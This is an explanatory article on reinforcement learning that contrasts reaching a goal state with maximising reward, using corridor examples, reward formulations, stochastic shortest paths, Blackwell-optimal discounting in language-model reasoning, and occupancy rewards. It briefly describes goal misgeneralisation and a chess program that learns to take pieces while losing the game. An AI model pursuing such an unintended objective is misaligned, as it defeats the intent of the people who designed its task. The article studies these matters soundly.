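# When reaching a goal differs from maximising reward in reinforcement learning

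## Goals, rewards and the set of optimal actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. The program acts, the situation around it changes, and it receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, the learning method adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. People usually build such a system to get something done, such as moving a robot arm into position or finding the way out of a maze. They can judge the result by checking whether the program reaches that goal, or by comparing its total reward with the best possible total. Often a program passes both checks or fails both, but it can pass either one and fail the other.

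### A corridor with five cells

The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines the usual terms in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is the program that makes the choices, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and a reward and a new state follow. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each new state after each action in each state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, so a state has to include anything about the past that matters to what happens next. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

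A simple example is a corridor of five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in cell 1 and can step left or right, but stepping left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. The goal is cell 5, four steps from the start. Reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory (the run of states, actions and rewards that the agent passes through), with later rewards weighted down:

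G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1. A reward that comes k steps ahead has weight γ to the power k − 1. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* justifies discounting on the grounds that some tasks never end, and a plain sum of rewards over an endless task can be infinite. In the corridor, discounting is used to make a delayed reward count for less.

With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns its reward of 1 on the fourth step, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the agent steps back once, visiting cells 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it takes six steps and its return is 0.9⁵ = 0.590. The agent reaches cell 5 with certainty on either route.

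### Where the detour goes wrong

Comparing whole routes shows that the detour is worse, but finding the step that makes it worse requires the *optimal action value*, the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state, so we can calculate the values backwards from the goal. Stepping right from cell 4 gives an immediate reward of 1. Stepping right from cell 3 gives no reward and leads to cell 4, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Stepping left from cell 3 leads to cell 2, where the best action has a value of 0.81, so stepping left has a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

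| Cell | Value of stepping right | Value of stepping left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.810 |

The *optimal action set* of a state contains all the actions with the highest optimal action value. In every cell of the corridor, the set contains only "right". The detour therefore has only one suboptimal action, the step from cell 3 back to cell 2.

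The set of optimal actions can contain more than one action. On an open grid with the goal one cell up and one cell to the right, going up first and going right first are equally good. *DrS* (2024), a paper on learning rewards for multi-stage robot tasks, states that an optimal policy in a goal task with γ below 1 takes the shortest paths, and that there may be more than one. The set also depends on the reward function and the discount factor, so *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) writes the set of optimal policies as a function of both.

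A policy that gives positive probability only to actions in the optimal set is optimal. Action values already account for all later reward, so an agent can pick the best action at each step without looking further ahead. In the corridor, this works only because γ is below 1. With γ = 1, every route that reaches the goal returns 1, however long it takes, so moving left and moving right have equal value in every cell. An agent could then always move left, choosing only actions from the optimal set, and stay at the wall forever.

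A *reward-optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. A policy's *regret* is the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own. The detour's regret is 0.729 − 0.590 = 0.139. The same figure follows from the table. Stepping back from cell 3 loses 0.900 − 0.729 = 0.171, and because this happens two steps into the route, the loss is multiplied by 0.9², which gives 0.139.

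"Best achievable" needs some care when the policy is a neural network. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, take the best over the policies that the network can represent, and then assume that an optimal one is among them. Without that assumption a small network could have zero regret and still do badly. (They also discount the very first reward, which would give the direct route 0.656 and the detour 0.531. The extra factor hits every policy alike, so it changes no ranking.)

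### Arriving, and arriving optimally

A *goal-reaching policy* arrives at the goal state with probability 1, regardless of time or cost. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for robots and other controlled machines in *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*. They point out that a robot may reach its target pose by a poor route and with wasted effort. Classical controllers can already get it there, but getting it there optimally is hard.

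Their formal condition requires that, from every starting state, the probability of failing to reach the goal is at most η, a tolerance set in advance. With η = 0, the policy must reach the goal with probability 1. ICLR Blogposts' *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* uses a much looser condition, counting a policy as "proper" if its probability of being at the goal is above zero at some finite time, so a policy that reaches the goal in one run out of a thousand qualifies. Because these thresholds differ so much, the cases below give the probability of reaching the goal wherever arrival is uncertain.

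A policy chooses actions from the current state alone, but the detouring agent goes left from cell 3 on its first visit and right on its second. Its state therefore has to include whether it has already stepped back. Without that information, a deterministic agent that goes left from cell 3 once will go left every time, moving between cells 2 and 3 forever with a return of 0. If it instead goes left or right from cell 3 with equal probability, it reaches the goal with probability 1, and its expected return is about 0.613.

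Expected return and the probability of reaching the goal can rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose an agent chooses at random at the start, taking the direct route with probability 0.95 and otherwise staying in cell 1 forever. Its expected return is 0.95 × 0.729 = 0.693, which is higher than the detour's 0.590, even though the detour always reaches the goal and this agent fails 5% of the time.

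Some agents have to reach different goals on different occasions. A *goal-conditioned policy* receives the goal as an input along with the state. Given cell 5 it might step right, and given cell 1 it might step left. Such a policy may use this input badly and fail to reach the goal. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), on training these policies with human feedback, contains two ways of scoring them. One is the probability of being at the goal when the episode ends, and the other is a discounted sum of rewards for being there. If the agent has six steps and waits in cell 5 once it arrives, the direct route and the detour both have probability 1 of ending at the goal, and only their discounted sums differ.

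Putting arrival and optimality together gives four combinations.

| | Takes only optimal actions | Takes some action outside the optimal set |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives with probability 1 | Direct route: return 0.729 | One step back: return 0.590 |
| Arrives with probability below 1 | Empty in this corridor | Shuttling between cells 2 and 3: return 0 |

The box for optimal agents that might not reach the goal is empty because, with this reward, the only way to get 0.729 is to be in cell 5 after four steps. Other rewards for arrival may not keep the box empty, and a reward for something other than arrival can make an agent that misses the goal optimal. Osinenko and colleagues give one case where the box stays empty. If the reward is zero at the goal and negative everywhere else, with no discounting, the optimal policy meets their goal-reaching condition. The following sections give examples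 for all four boxes, from decision problems small enough to solve by hand to trained networks and language-model agents.

### What training prefers

A learning method has to produce one policy, but training rarely narrows the choice to one. Suppose training always starts the agent in cell 3. Any policy that steps right in cells 3 and 4 then earns the best possible return, whatever it would do in cells 1 and 2, because the agent never visits them. With two actions available in each of those two cells, four deterministic policies earn this return. If the agent starts in cell 1 instead, only the policy that steps right in every cell reaches the goal.

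*Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, plays with exceptional skill but might choose very badly in positions that never come up against expert opponents.

*Inductive bias* is whatever leads a learning method to one policy rather than others that fit its training equally well, or nearly so. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the definition to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 used "bias" for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. The term is neutral here. Mitchell argued that the examples alone never settle the choice, so a method needs some bias to generalise at all. That bias can still be a bad one, because at least one of the generalisations that fit the examples gets every new case wrong.

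Engineers can add a preference for simpler models to the objective by penalising complexity. *Implicit regularisation* is an inductive bias that comes from the training procedure, with no penalty term in the objective. Researchers looked for it because neural networks often do well on new data even without a penalty, according to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022). According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the preference can come from the algorithm, the starting weights, the way the model encodes its parameters, or the path that training takes, and none of these guarantees good results on new data.

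Whether a bias chooses among the optimal actions or leads outside them matters a lot for the gap between goals and rewards. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) proves a result about the first kind of bias, which is harmless. In an actor-critic method, the critic estimates action values and the actor shifts probability towards the actions with higher estimates. The paper's version has no penalty term and no forced exploration. With high probability it still finds a nearly optimal policy, and while learning it stays within a bounded distance of the optimal policy that spreads its probability evenly over each state's optimal action set. On the open grid, that policy moves up or right with equal probability, which loses no reward because either move begins a shortest path.

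The pull is weak, however. The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and its bound is ln k + 1/(1 − γ)², where k is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 101, so an optimal action's probability cannot reach zero but can still be tiny. The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the features describing state and action.

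Elliott and colleagues give an example in which the agent loses reward. They trained a network to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese in a gridworld. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and placed at random in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it went directly to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way. Only in the last phase did it go straight to the cheese. Regret dropped sharply at each change, while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. Their theory, which uses an idealised Bayesian learner as a model of the real training process, predicts that simple policies with high regret come before complicated ones with low regret. This is one small gridworld, and the agent did eventually learn to go straight to the cheese, but stopping the training early would have left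 an agent that took non-optimal actions and could miss cheese lying off its usual path.

Training in the corridor from cell 3 is a trickier case, because no amount of extra training from that cell would help. All four policies tie on their training record, but three of them step left in cell 1 or cell 2, where left is outside the optimal set. Policies that tie in training can therefore choose actions with different values. The same problem arises with linear controllers trained from a few starting states.

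### Two meanings of "goal"

Cell 5 is a goal in the plainest sense. It is a state in the problem, and anyone can check whether the agent is in it. People also use "the goal an agent *has*" to mean an aim they attribute to the agent because of how it behaves.

Research on *goal misgeneralisation* uses "goal" in the attributed sense. The term describes an agent that, in new situations, competently pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward function used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the one the agent appears to optimise. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is worded just as cautiously, saying that the model "behaves as though it is optimizing an unintended goal".

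Suppose a lamp marks the goal cell, and during training the lamp always hangs over cell 5. An agent that heads for the lamp and an agent that heads right will do the same thing at every step, so watching them for longer won't tell them apart. If we move the lamp to cell 1 and start both agents in cell 3, the first goes left and the second goes right. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) bases a test of intention on this idea, in which an observer changes something in the environment and sees whether the agent adapts its behaviour.

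Some writers also use "goal" for the reward function itself, as Turner and colleagues do when they write about achieving a goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts forward the idea behind this usage, the *reward hypothesis*, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of some reward. On that view, if an agent earns the most reward but misses the goal, the reward was written wrongly. The chapter gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might learn to take them even if it loses the game. In the corridor example, by contrast, the reward is written correctly, but an agent that takes the detour reaches the goal without being optimal.

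From here on, "goal state" means a state in the problem, and "attributed goal" means an aim that an observer infers from behaviour. Reward functions are not called goals.

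## One goal written as four different rewards

The corridor agent earned 1 for reaching cell 5, and discounting made a late arrival worth less. That is only one way to turn "reach the goal" into numbers. Four are common:

- a reward of 1 on arrival, with no discounting (the *plain arrival reward*);
- the same reward with γ below 1 (the *discounted arrival reward*);
- a cost of 1 for every step until arrival, with no discounting (the *step cost*);
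- a reward for every step spent at the goal, with discounting (the *occupancy reward*).

In the corridor, the direct route is optimal under all four rewards. The optimal behaviour depends on the reward when an agent has to choose between arriving soon and arriving for certain.

### A fast route and a safe one

Suppose an agent can take one of two routes. Route A reaches the goal after 10 steps with probability 0.95, and otherwise leads to a dead end the agent can never leave. Route B always reaches the goal after 20 steps. The agent can stay at the goal once it gets there.

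With the plain arrival reward, a policy's expected return is its probability of arriving, so A has an expected return of 0.95 and B has 1. With the discounted arrival reward and γ = 0.9, A has an expected return of 0.95 × 0.9⁹ = 0.368 and B has 0.9¹⁹ = 0.135. Route A has more than twice the expected return of route B, although it misses the goal one time in twenty.

| Reward | Route A | Route B | Better route |
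|---|---|---|---|
| Plain arrival reward | 0.95 | 1 | B |
| Discounted arrival reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.135 | A |
| Step cost | infinite | 20 | B |
| Occupancy reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.135 | A |

This example fills the box that the corridor example left empty. At γ = 0.9, an agent that takes route A acts optimally but reaches the goal with probability below 1, even though another route was certain to reach it. Route A is the better choice under the discounted reward, so the agent has not failed to learn.

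The two routes tie when 0.95γ⁹ = γ¹⁹, which means γ¹⁰ = 0.95, or γ ≈ 0.9949. Above that value, B is better. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, A is still better, at 0.868 to B's 0.826.

### When every safe action ties

The plain arrival reward ranks B above A, as someone who cares only about arriving would want. But with γ = 1, an action's optimal value is the highest achievable probability of arriving after taking it. Every action that keeps certain arrival possible therefore ties at a value of 1, and the reward gives no guidance on choosing among them. This tie let the corridor agent step left forever. On a map with a loop, an agent could circle forever in the same way, because the goal is just as reachable after each lap.

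Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994) explains the trap by separating two properties of a policy. A *conserving* policy takes only actions with the highest value, so it never gives up any of the return still available to it. An *equalising* policy leaves no expected return uncollected in the long run. Write V*(s) for the best achievable expected return from state s. With no discounting, a conserving policy satisfies this equation after any number of steps n:

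V*(start) = expected reward collected so far + expected V* of the current state

For the agent that always steps left, the equation reads 1 = 0 + 1, however large n becomes. The agent is conserving but not equalising, because the return it could have earned stays in the last term. If the last term shrinks to zero, the policy has collected all the available return and is optimal.

Discounting removes the trap because it multiplies the last term by γⁿ, which goes to zero whatever the agent does. Every conserving policy is then also equalising.

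Random choices can also get the agent unstuck. If it steps left or right with equal probability in every cell, it reaches cell 5 with probability 1 and earns the full return. It takes 20 steps on average, compared with 4 on the direct route, but its regret is zero under the plain arrival reward.

### Paying for each step

A step cost makes wasted steps count without any discounting. The resulting problem is a *stochastic shortest path* problem, in which the agent tries to reach the goal at the lowest expected total cost. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) gives the standard form. The agent stays at the goal once it arrives and pays nothing more. If J*(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, then J* is zero at the goal, and everywhere else

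J*(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [c(s, a, s′) + J*(s′)]

where P gives the transition probabilities, c is the cost of the step, and the sum runs over possible next states s′. In the corridor, J* is 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the first four cells. Stepping back from cell 3 costs 1 + 3 = 4 in total, while stepping forward costs 1 + 1 = 2, so the two actions no longer tie.

A *proper* policy in this literature is our goal-reaching policy, one that arrives with probability 1. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) requires this from every state. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) requires only a positive chance of arriving within N steps from every state. The two conditions are equivalent when there are finitely many states, because the chance of arriving within N steps is then at least some p > 0 from every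 state. The chance of not having arrived after k blocks of N steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

The theory assumes that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) takes these assumptions from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. Together they guarantee that an optimal policy exists and is proper. A cost of 1 per step meets the second assumption because an agent that never arrives accumulates cost forever. Route A has a 5% chance of never arriving, so its expected cost is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the chance were one in a million.

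If some steps have zero cost, an agent can again get trapped circling through them. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* adds a small positive cost to every step, so every improper policy has infinite expected cost from some state.

No policy can reach the goal from a dead end, so if "proper" means reaching the goal from every state, the problem with routes A and B has no proper policy. The comparison works only if we judge each route from the starting state. If every route had some risk of a dead end, every expected cost would be infinite, and the step cost could not distinguish a route that fails 5% of the time from one that fails half the time.

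Practical training runs usually have a time limit, which changes the answer again. If an episode stops after H steps, route A has an expected penalty of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × H. With a limit of 100 steps this is 14.5, which is less than route B's 20. Route B has the smaller penalty only when the limit is above 210 steps. Ending the episode as soon as the agent enters the dead end is even worse, because failing then stops the penalty. If the dead end is five steps away, walking straight into it has a penalty of 5, which makes it the best option under this reward.

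Discounting the step cost also removes the infinity. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) uses a reward of −1 until the agent is close enough to the goal and 0 after that, with γ below 1. An agent that arrives after T steps has a total discounted cost of (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), where γᵀ is taken as 0 if it never arrives. Ranking policies by their average cost gives the same order as the discounted arrival reward. At γ = 0.9, route A costs 6.69 and route B costs 8.78, so A is again the better route.

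*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* treats a discounted problem as a stochastic shortest path problem in which every policy is proper. One can read γ as the chance that the process continues after each step, so the process eventually ends under every policy. But it ends at a random cut-off, which may have nothing to do with reaching the goal.

### How close to 1 is close enough

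Route B is optimal for every γ between about 0.9949 and 1, so raising γ within that range doesn't change the optimal route. We call a policy *Blackwell optimal* if there is some threshold below 1 such that the policy is optimal for every γ between that threshold and 1. The *Blackwell discount factor* is the value above which the set of optimal policies stops changing. For routes A and B, it is about 0.9949.

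In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). A special action ends the answer. A program called a verifier then gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The goal is a correct answer, and the length of the path is the length of the response.

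Their theorem covers problems with a fixed maximum length and a verifier of this kind. Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest probability of success and, among policies that share this probability, the shortest successful responses on average. So when γ is close enough to 1, discounting prioritises accuracy over brevity.

The proof expands the expected return around γ = 1. If p is the probability of success and L is the mean length of a successful response, the return is

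p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)] + a remainder of order (1 − γ)²

As γ approaches 1, the term containing L shrinks, and which policy is better depends on p. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L is better. Without the remainder, the same expression gives an approximate tie between routes A and B at γ ≈ 0.9952, close to the exact value of 0.9949.

If there are finitely many policies to choose from, each problem has a Blackwell discount factor below 1. A language model that samples its tokens has infinitely many possible policies, so Ayoub and colleagues also analyse the version that always picks the most probable token, which has finitely many. For a finite set of questions, the largest of their Blackwell discount factors is high enough for all of them. But the same γ may be too low for a new question, and in practice nobody knows these thresholds in advance.

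*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which, for any γ below 1, the discounted optimum goes round a loop forever, although leaving the loop gives a better total reward. This doesn't contradict the points above, because one of the rewards in the loop is equal to γ, so raising γ also changes the problem. If that reward is fixed at 0.9, leaving the loop becomes optimal once γ is above about 0.966.

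### Shorter reasoning with the same accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues tested the prediction by training four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with and without discounting. For two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, they used both GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH set. With discounting, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points in all four comparisons, while the mean response became 13% to 22% shorter. On GSM8K, for instance, Qwen2.5 7B's mean response fell from 218 tokens to 170 and its accuracy stayed at 91.1%.

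The two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, were trained on one collection of problems and tested on four others. Their responses became 14% to 43% shorter. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, for Phi-4 on a set of olympiad problems, and rose by about 10 points for both models on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. The theorem shows only that responses can be shorter without losing accuracy, so it does not predict this rise. Ayoub and colleagues leave open whether shorter reasoning helps a model on new problems.

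They chose γ by taking the discounted runs whose training accuracy was at least as high as the undiscounted run's and reporting the one with the shortest responses. This guaranteed that the reported run's training accuracy was no lower, so the effect of discounting on accuracy has to be judged on the test problems. In a sweep over γ with another model, Qwen3 1.7B, smaller values reliably shortened the responses but could lower accuracy, as one would expect once γ drops below the threshold.

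Besides choosing γ, they left the part of the reward for correct formatting undiscounted and counted only the reasoning tokens towards the delay. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes left out formatting tags that the verifier needed or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised large changes to the policy, since a model under pressure to be brief can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The experiments support the theorem's ordering, but the models were not maximising exactly the quantity in the theorem.

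### Being at the goal and staying there

The discounted arrival reward ignores whatever happens after the agent arrives. The occupancy reward keeps paying for as long as the agent is at the goal. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, set this reward to 1 − γ per step, which makes the expected return

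(1 − γ) × [P(at goal on step 1) + γ P(at goal on step 2) + γ² P(at goal on step 3) + …]

The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the return is the probability of finding the agent at the goal at a random time step drawn with those weights. This is the *discounted occupancy* of the goal, the discounted share of time that the policy spends there.

The same identity holds for the action value of a goal-conditioned policy. If the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on, the value for goal g equals the discounted occupancy of g. Using a reward of 1 per step instead of 1 − γ multiplies the value by 1/(1 − γ) but doesn't change the ranking of policies. A learning method can therefore estimate this action value by predicting where the agent will be, without treating it as a sum of rewards.

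The random moment also explains why the fast route wins at γ = 0.9. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the occupancy reward is equivalent to requiring the agent to be at the goal at an unknown deadline, which has a fixed chance of 1 − γ of falling on each step if it has not already passed. At γ = 0.9 the average deadline is 10 steps away, and the chance that it falls on step 20 or later is only 0.135, so an agent taking Route B usually arrives too late. If the agent stays at the goal once it arrives, the occupancy reward gives the same return as the discounted arrival reward, which is why those two rows of the table are identical.

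Yang and Pajarinen compare two interpretations of the goal-conditioned action value. If the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, researchers treat the value as a measure of the distance to the goal in steps. If the episode continues, they treat it as a scaled probability of being at the goal in the future.

Reading a discounted value as a distance needs some care, because the value depends on both how quickly and how surely the agent arrives. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) use such values in *SUN* to pick targets for an exploring agent. Their episodes end on arrival, so the value equals the expected γᵀ, where T is the arrival time. At γ = 0.9, certain arrival after 20 steps has the same value as arrival after 10 steps with probability 0.349. They prove that the probability of arriving within n steps is at least the value minus γⁿ⁺¹. For route A, this guarantees a probability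 of at least 0.22 within 20 steps, while the true probability is 0.95. So a high value is good evidence that the agent will arrive, but a low value may only mean that the goal is far away.

Occupancy also gives a stricter test of whether a goal-conditioned policy uses its goal input. Suppose any cell in the five-cell corridor can be the goal, and the agent can keep moving after reaching it. An agent that always steps right from cell 1 passes through cells 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it reaches four of the five goals while ignoring which one it was given. It averages 0.8 on the plain arrival reward but exactly 0.2 on the occupancy reward, because its shares of time in the five cells must add up to 1. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, with N possible goals, any policy that ignores its goal averages 1/N on the occupancy reward.

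### A fast route that overshoots

In a modified version of route A, the agent approaches the goal too fast to stop. It is at the goal's position on step 10 with probability 0.95, but by step 11 it has slid past and cannot get back. Route B is unchanged.

The change doesn't affect the discounted arrival reward. Route A still earns 0.368 at γ = 0.9, because the reward comes on first arrival. With the occupancy reward, A earns only one step's worth, 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.037, while B, which arrives and stays, earns 0.135. Route B is now better for any γ above about 0.83. If the agent on route A can return and stay, A is better again at γ = 0.9, provided the agent is back by step 22.

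This seems to clash with another result by Modirshanechi and colleagues. They prove that, with no time limit, a policy that chooses actions from the state and goal alone is optimal for the discounted arrival reward exactly when it is optimal for the occupancy reward. Their proof assumes that the goal is a single complete state, so how the agent arrives doesn't affect what it can do next. In the overshoot example, the goal is only a position, while the state also includes velocity. The agent can therefore reach the goal in different states, and it can stay only if it arrives slowly. Modirshanechi and colleagues list such goals among the cases their framework does not yet cover.

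They identify other conditions under which different versions of a goal share an optimal policy. If every action has only one possible outcome, a shortest-path policy is optimal for both rewards, with or without a time limit on arrival. If the agent can wait in any state and there is no discounting, the best chance of arriving within K steps equals the best chance of being at the goal on exactly step K, because an agent that arrives early can wait there.

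Without such conditions, even small differences in wording can change the best action. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove this with an agent that can walk to the goal in three steps or try to jump there. A failed jump lands it in a trap. The proof's conditions hold, for example, when the jump succeeds with probability 0.4 from the start and 0.5 after one step, and γ is 0.7.

| What earns the reward | Best plan |
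|---|---|
| Being at the goal, at every step | Walk all the way |
| Being at the goal on exactly step 2 | Walk one step, then jump |
| First reaching the goal within 2 steps, discounted | Jump at once |

Walking all the way earns 0.7² = 0.49 under the occupancy reward, more than the 0.4 for jumping at once. If the agent must be there on step 2, walking is too slow, and the jump with a 0.5 chance is the best option. If it must be there within two steps and delay reduces the reward, waiting for the better jump earns only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so it should jump immediately. Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that training on one version and testing on another may greatly reduce performance. Their proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in practice.

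### Paying for distance

Engineers who design controllers often use a quadratic cost, which penalises the agent at every step by the square of its distance from the goal. This gives the agent feedback everywhere, while the other rewards give little until it reaches the goal. Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, compare the quadratic cost with a reward that is high near the goal and falls off in a bell curve. The bell curve is a smooth version of the occupancy reward. In a continuous space with random disturbances, an agent will almost never hit one exact point, so it has to be rewarded for being close.

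Suppose one policy stays at distance 10 from the goal for ten steps and then sits exactly at the goal, while another stays at distance 3 forever. With γ = 0.9 and a cost of half the squared distance, the total discounted cost is 326 for the policy that arrives and 45 for the one that never does, so the quadratic cost strongly favours the second policy. The bell-curve reward, exp(−½ × distance²), favours the first, with a discounted total of 3.49 against 0.11. The quadratic cost favours the policy that arrives only when γ is above about 0.991.

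Lawrence and Mesbah prove that G is at least exp(−C), where C is the expected discounted quadratic cost and G is the expected discounted bell-curve reward, both multiplied by 1 − γ. A low quadratic cost therefore guarantees a high bell-curve reward, but a high cost doesn't imply a low reward. The hovering policy meets the bound exactly because its distance from the goal never changes. For the arriving policy, the bound is practically zero while G is 0.349. They also consider linear systems with random disturbances, where the standard controller for quadratic costs sets its action in proportion to the state. The best policy for the goal-based objective is nonlinear in these systems, so the standard controller always does worse on that objective.

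One experiment tested the difference on a double inverted pendulum, two linked rods that a controller has to swing upright and balance. Policies were trained with each objective, using two optimisation methods. With SOAP, the stronger method, the bell-curve policy kept the rods upright consistently, while the quadratic one balanced them only briefly. With Adam, the more common method, the bell-curve policy came close for a moment and the quadratic one failed to balance the rods at all.

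Lawrence and Mesbah take this as evidence that the best goal-based policy is better than the best quadratic one. But the choice of optimiser also made a large difference, so the quadratic policies may have failed because training did not find a good solution, even if one existed. All training covered only the first 75 time steps, so even the successful policy might let the rods fall later.

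## Turning any reward problem into a goal problem

Each of the four rewards above expresses a goal as numbers. Chongyi Zheng, Mahsa Bastankhah, Grace Liu and Benjamin Eysenbach describe the opposite conversion in a 2026 post for ICLR Blogposts. It takes any reward and creates a new goal state, which the agent reaches with a probability proportional to its expected return. If this works for every reward, it might seem to remove the difference between reaching a goal and maximising reward.

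### Swimming across a river

Their example is RiverSwim, a chain of states representing positions across a river. The agent chooses to move left or right, but its moves don't always succeed. It earns 1 per step at the right-hand end. Anywhere else, moving left earns 0.005 and moving right earns nothing. An agent that settles for the small reward may never discover the large one.

The conversion needs rewards between 0 and 1, which RiverSwim already has. For other problems, we subtract the lowest possible reward from every reward and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest, so rewards of −1, 0 and 3 become 0, 0.25 and 1. We then add a success state and a failure state, neither of which the agent can leave. If the agent takes an action with reward r, one of three things happens:

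| What happens next | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent moves on as in the original problem | γ |
| The agent enters the success state | (1 − γ) × r |
| The agent enters the failure state | (1 − γ) × (1 − r) |

The new problem gives no reward along the way, and its only goal is the success state. At γ = 0.9, every step has a 10% chance of ending the process. The agent always succeeds if the process ends at the right-hand end of the river, succeeds one time in 200 if it ends after a step left somewhere else, and always fails if it ends after a step right on the way across.

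Suppose the agent starts at the left-hand end, crosses in n steps without being pushed back, and can then stay on the right. Its success probability is 0.9ⁿ, because the process has to last through the crossing. If it always moves left instead, its success probability is 0.005. Crossing is therefore better for any river of up to 50 steps. On a 60-step river, crossing succeeds with probability only 0.0018, so the best way to reach the success state is to stay on the left. Staying on the left is also the best policy under the original rewards at this discount factor.

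### Why the success probability equals the return

The process stops with probability 1 − γ on every step, whatever the agent does, so the agent reaches step k with probability γ to the power k − 1.

While the process is running, the agent moves around exactly as it did in the original problem. Because the chance of stopping is the same everywhere, the runs that last until step k are not a biased sample of all runs. The expected reward on step k among these runs is E[Rₖ], the same as in the original problem. To succeed on step k, the process has to last until then, stop on that step, and end in the success state rather than the failure state:

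P(success on step k) = γᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − γ) × E[Rₖ]

The agent can enter the success state only once, so we can add up these probabilities:

P(success) = (1 − γ) × (E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + γ²E[R₃] + …)

The second bracket is the expected return. Multiplying it by 1 − γ gives the *normalised return*, a weighted average of the expected rewards. Zheng and colleagues reach the same result by working out the distribution of when the agent first enters the success state.

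The factor 1 − γ is the same for every policy, so both problems rank policies in the same order and have the same optimal policies. A policy's regret in the new problem is 1 − γ times its regret in the original. Rescaling the rewards beforehand doesn't affect the order either, because it subtracts the same number from every policy's normalised return and divides the result by the same number.

The new problem uses the plain arrival reward. Its process ends with probability 1 under every policy, so an agent can't stall forever while choosing only optimal actions, as it can in the corridor.

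### Playing safe or investing

Suppose an agent chooses between two plans. "Safe" pays 0.3 on every step. "Invest" pays nothing on the first step and 0.5 on every step after that. At γ = 0.9, the success probabilities build up as follows:

| | Safe | Invest |
|---|---|---|
| Success on step 1 | 0.0300 | 0 |
| Success on step 2 | 0.0270 | 0.0450 |
| Success on step 3 | 0.0243 | 0.0405 |
| Success on any step | 0.30 | 0.45 |

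The expected returns in the original problem are 3 and 4.5, ten times the success probabilities, so investing is better in both versions.

This match depends on leaving the new problem undiscounted. Many goal-reaching algorithms apply a discount factor of their own, which we can call γ′. An agent that succeeds on step k then has its success weighted by γ′ to the power k. The chance of lasting until step k already shrinks by a factor of γ per step, so the two discounts multiply. Zheng and colleagues prove that the value of a policy becomes

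(1 − γ)γ′ / (1 − γγ′) × normalised return at discount factor γγ′

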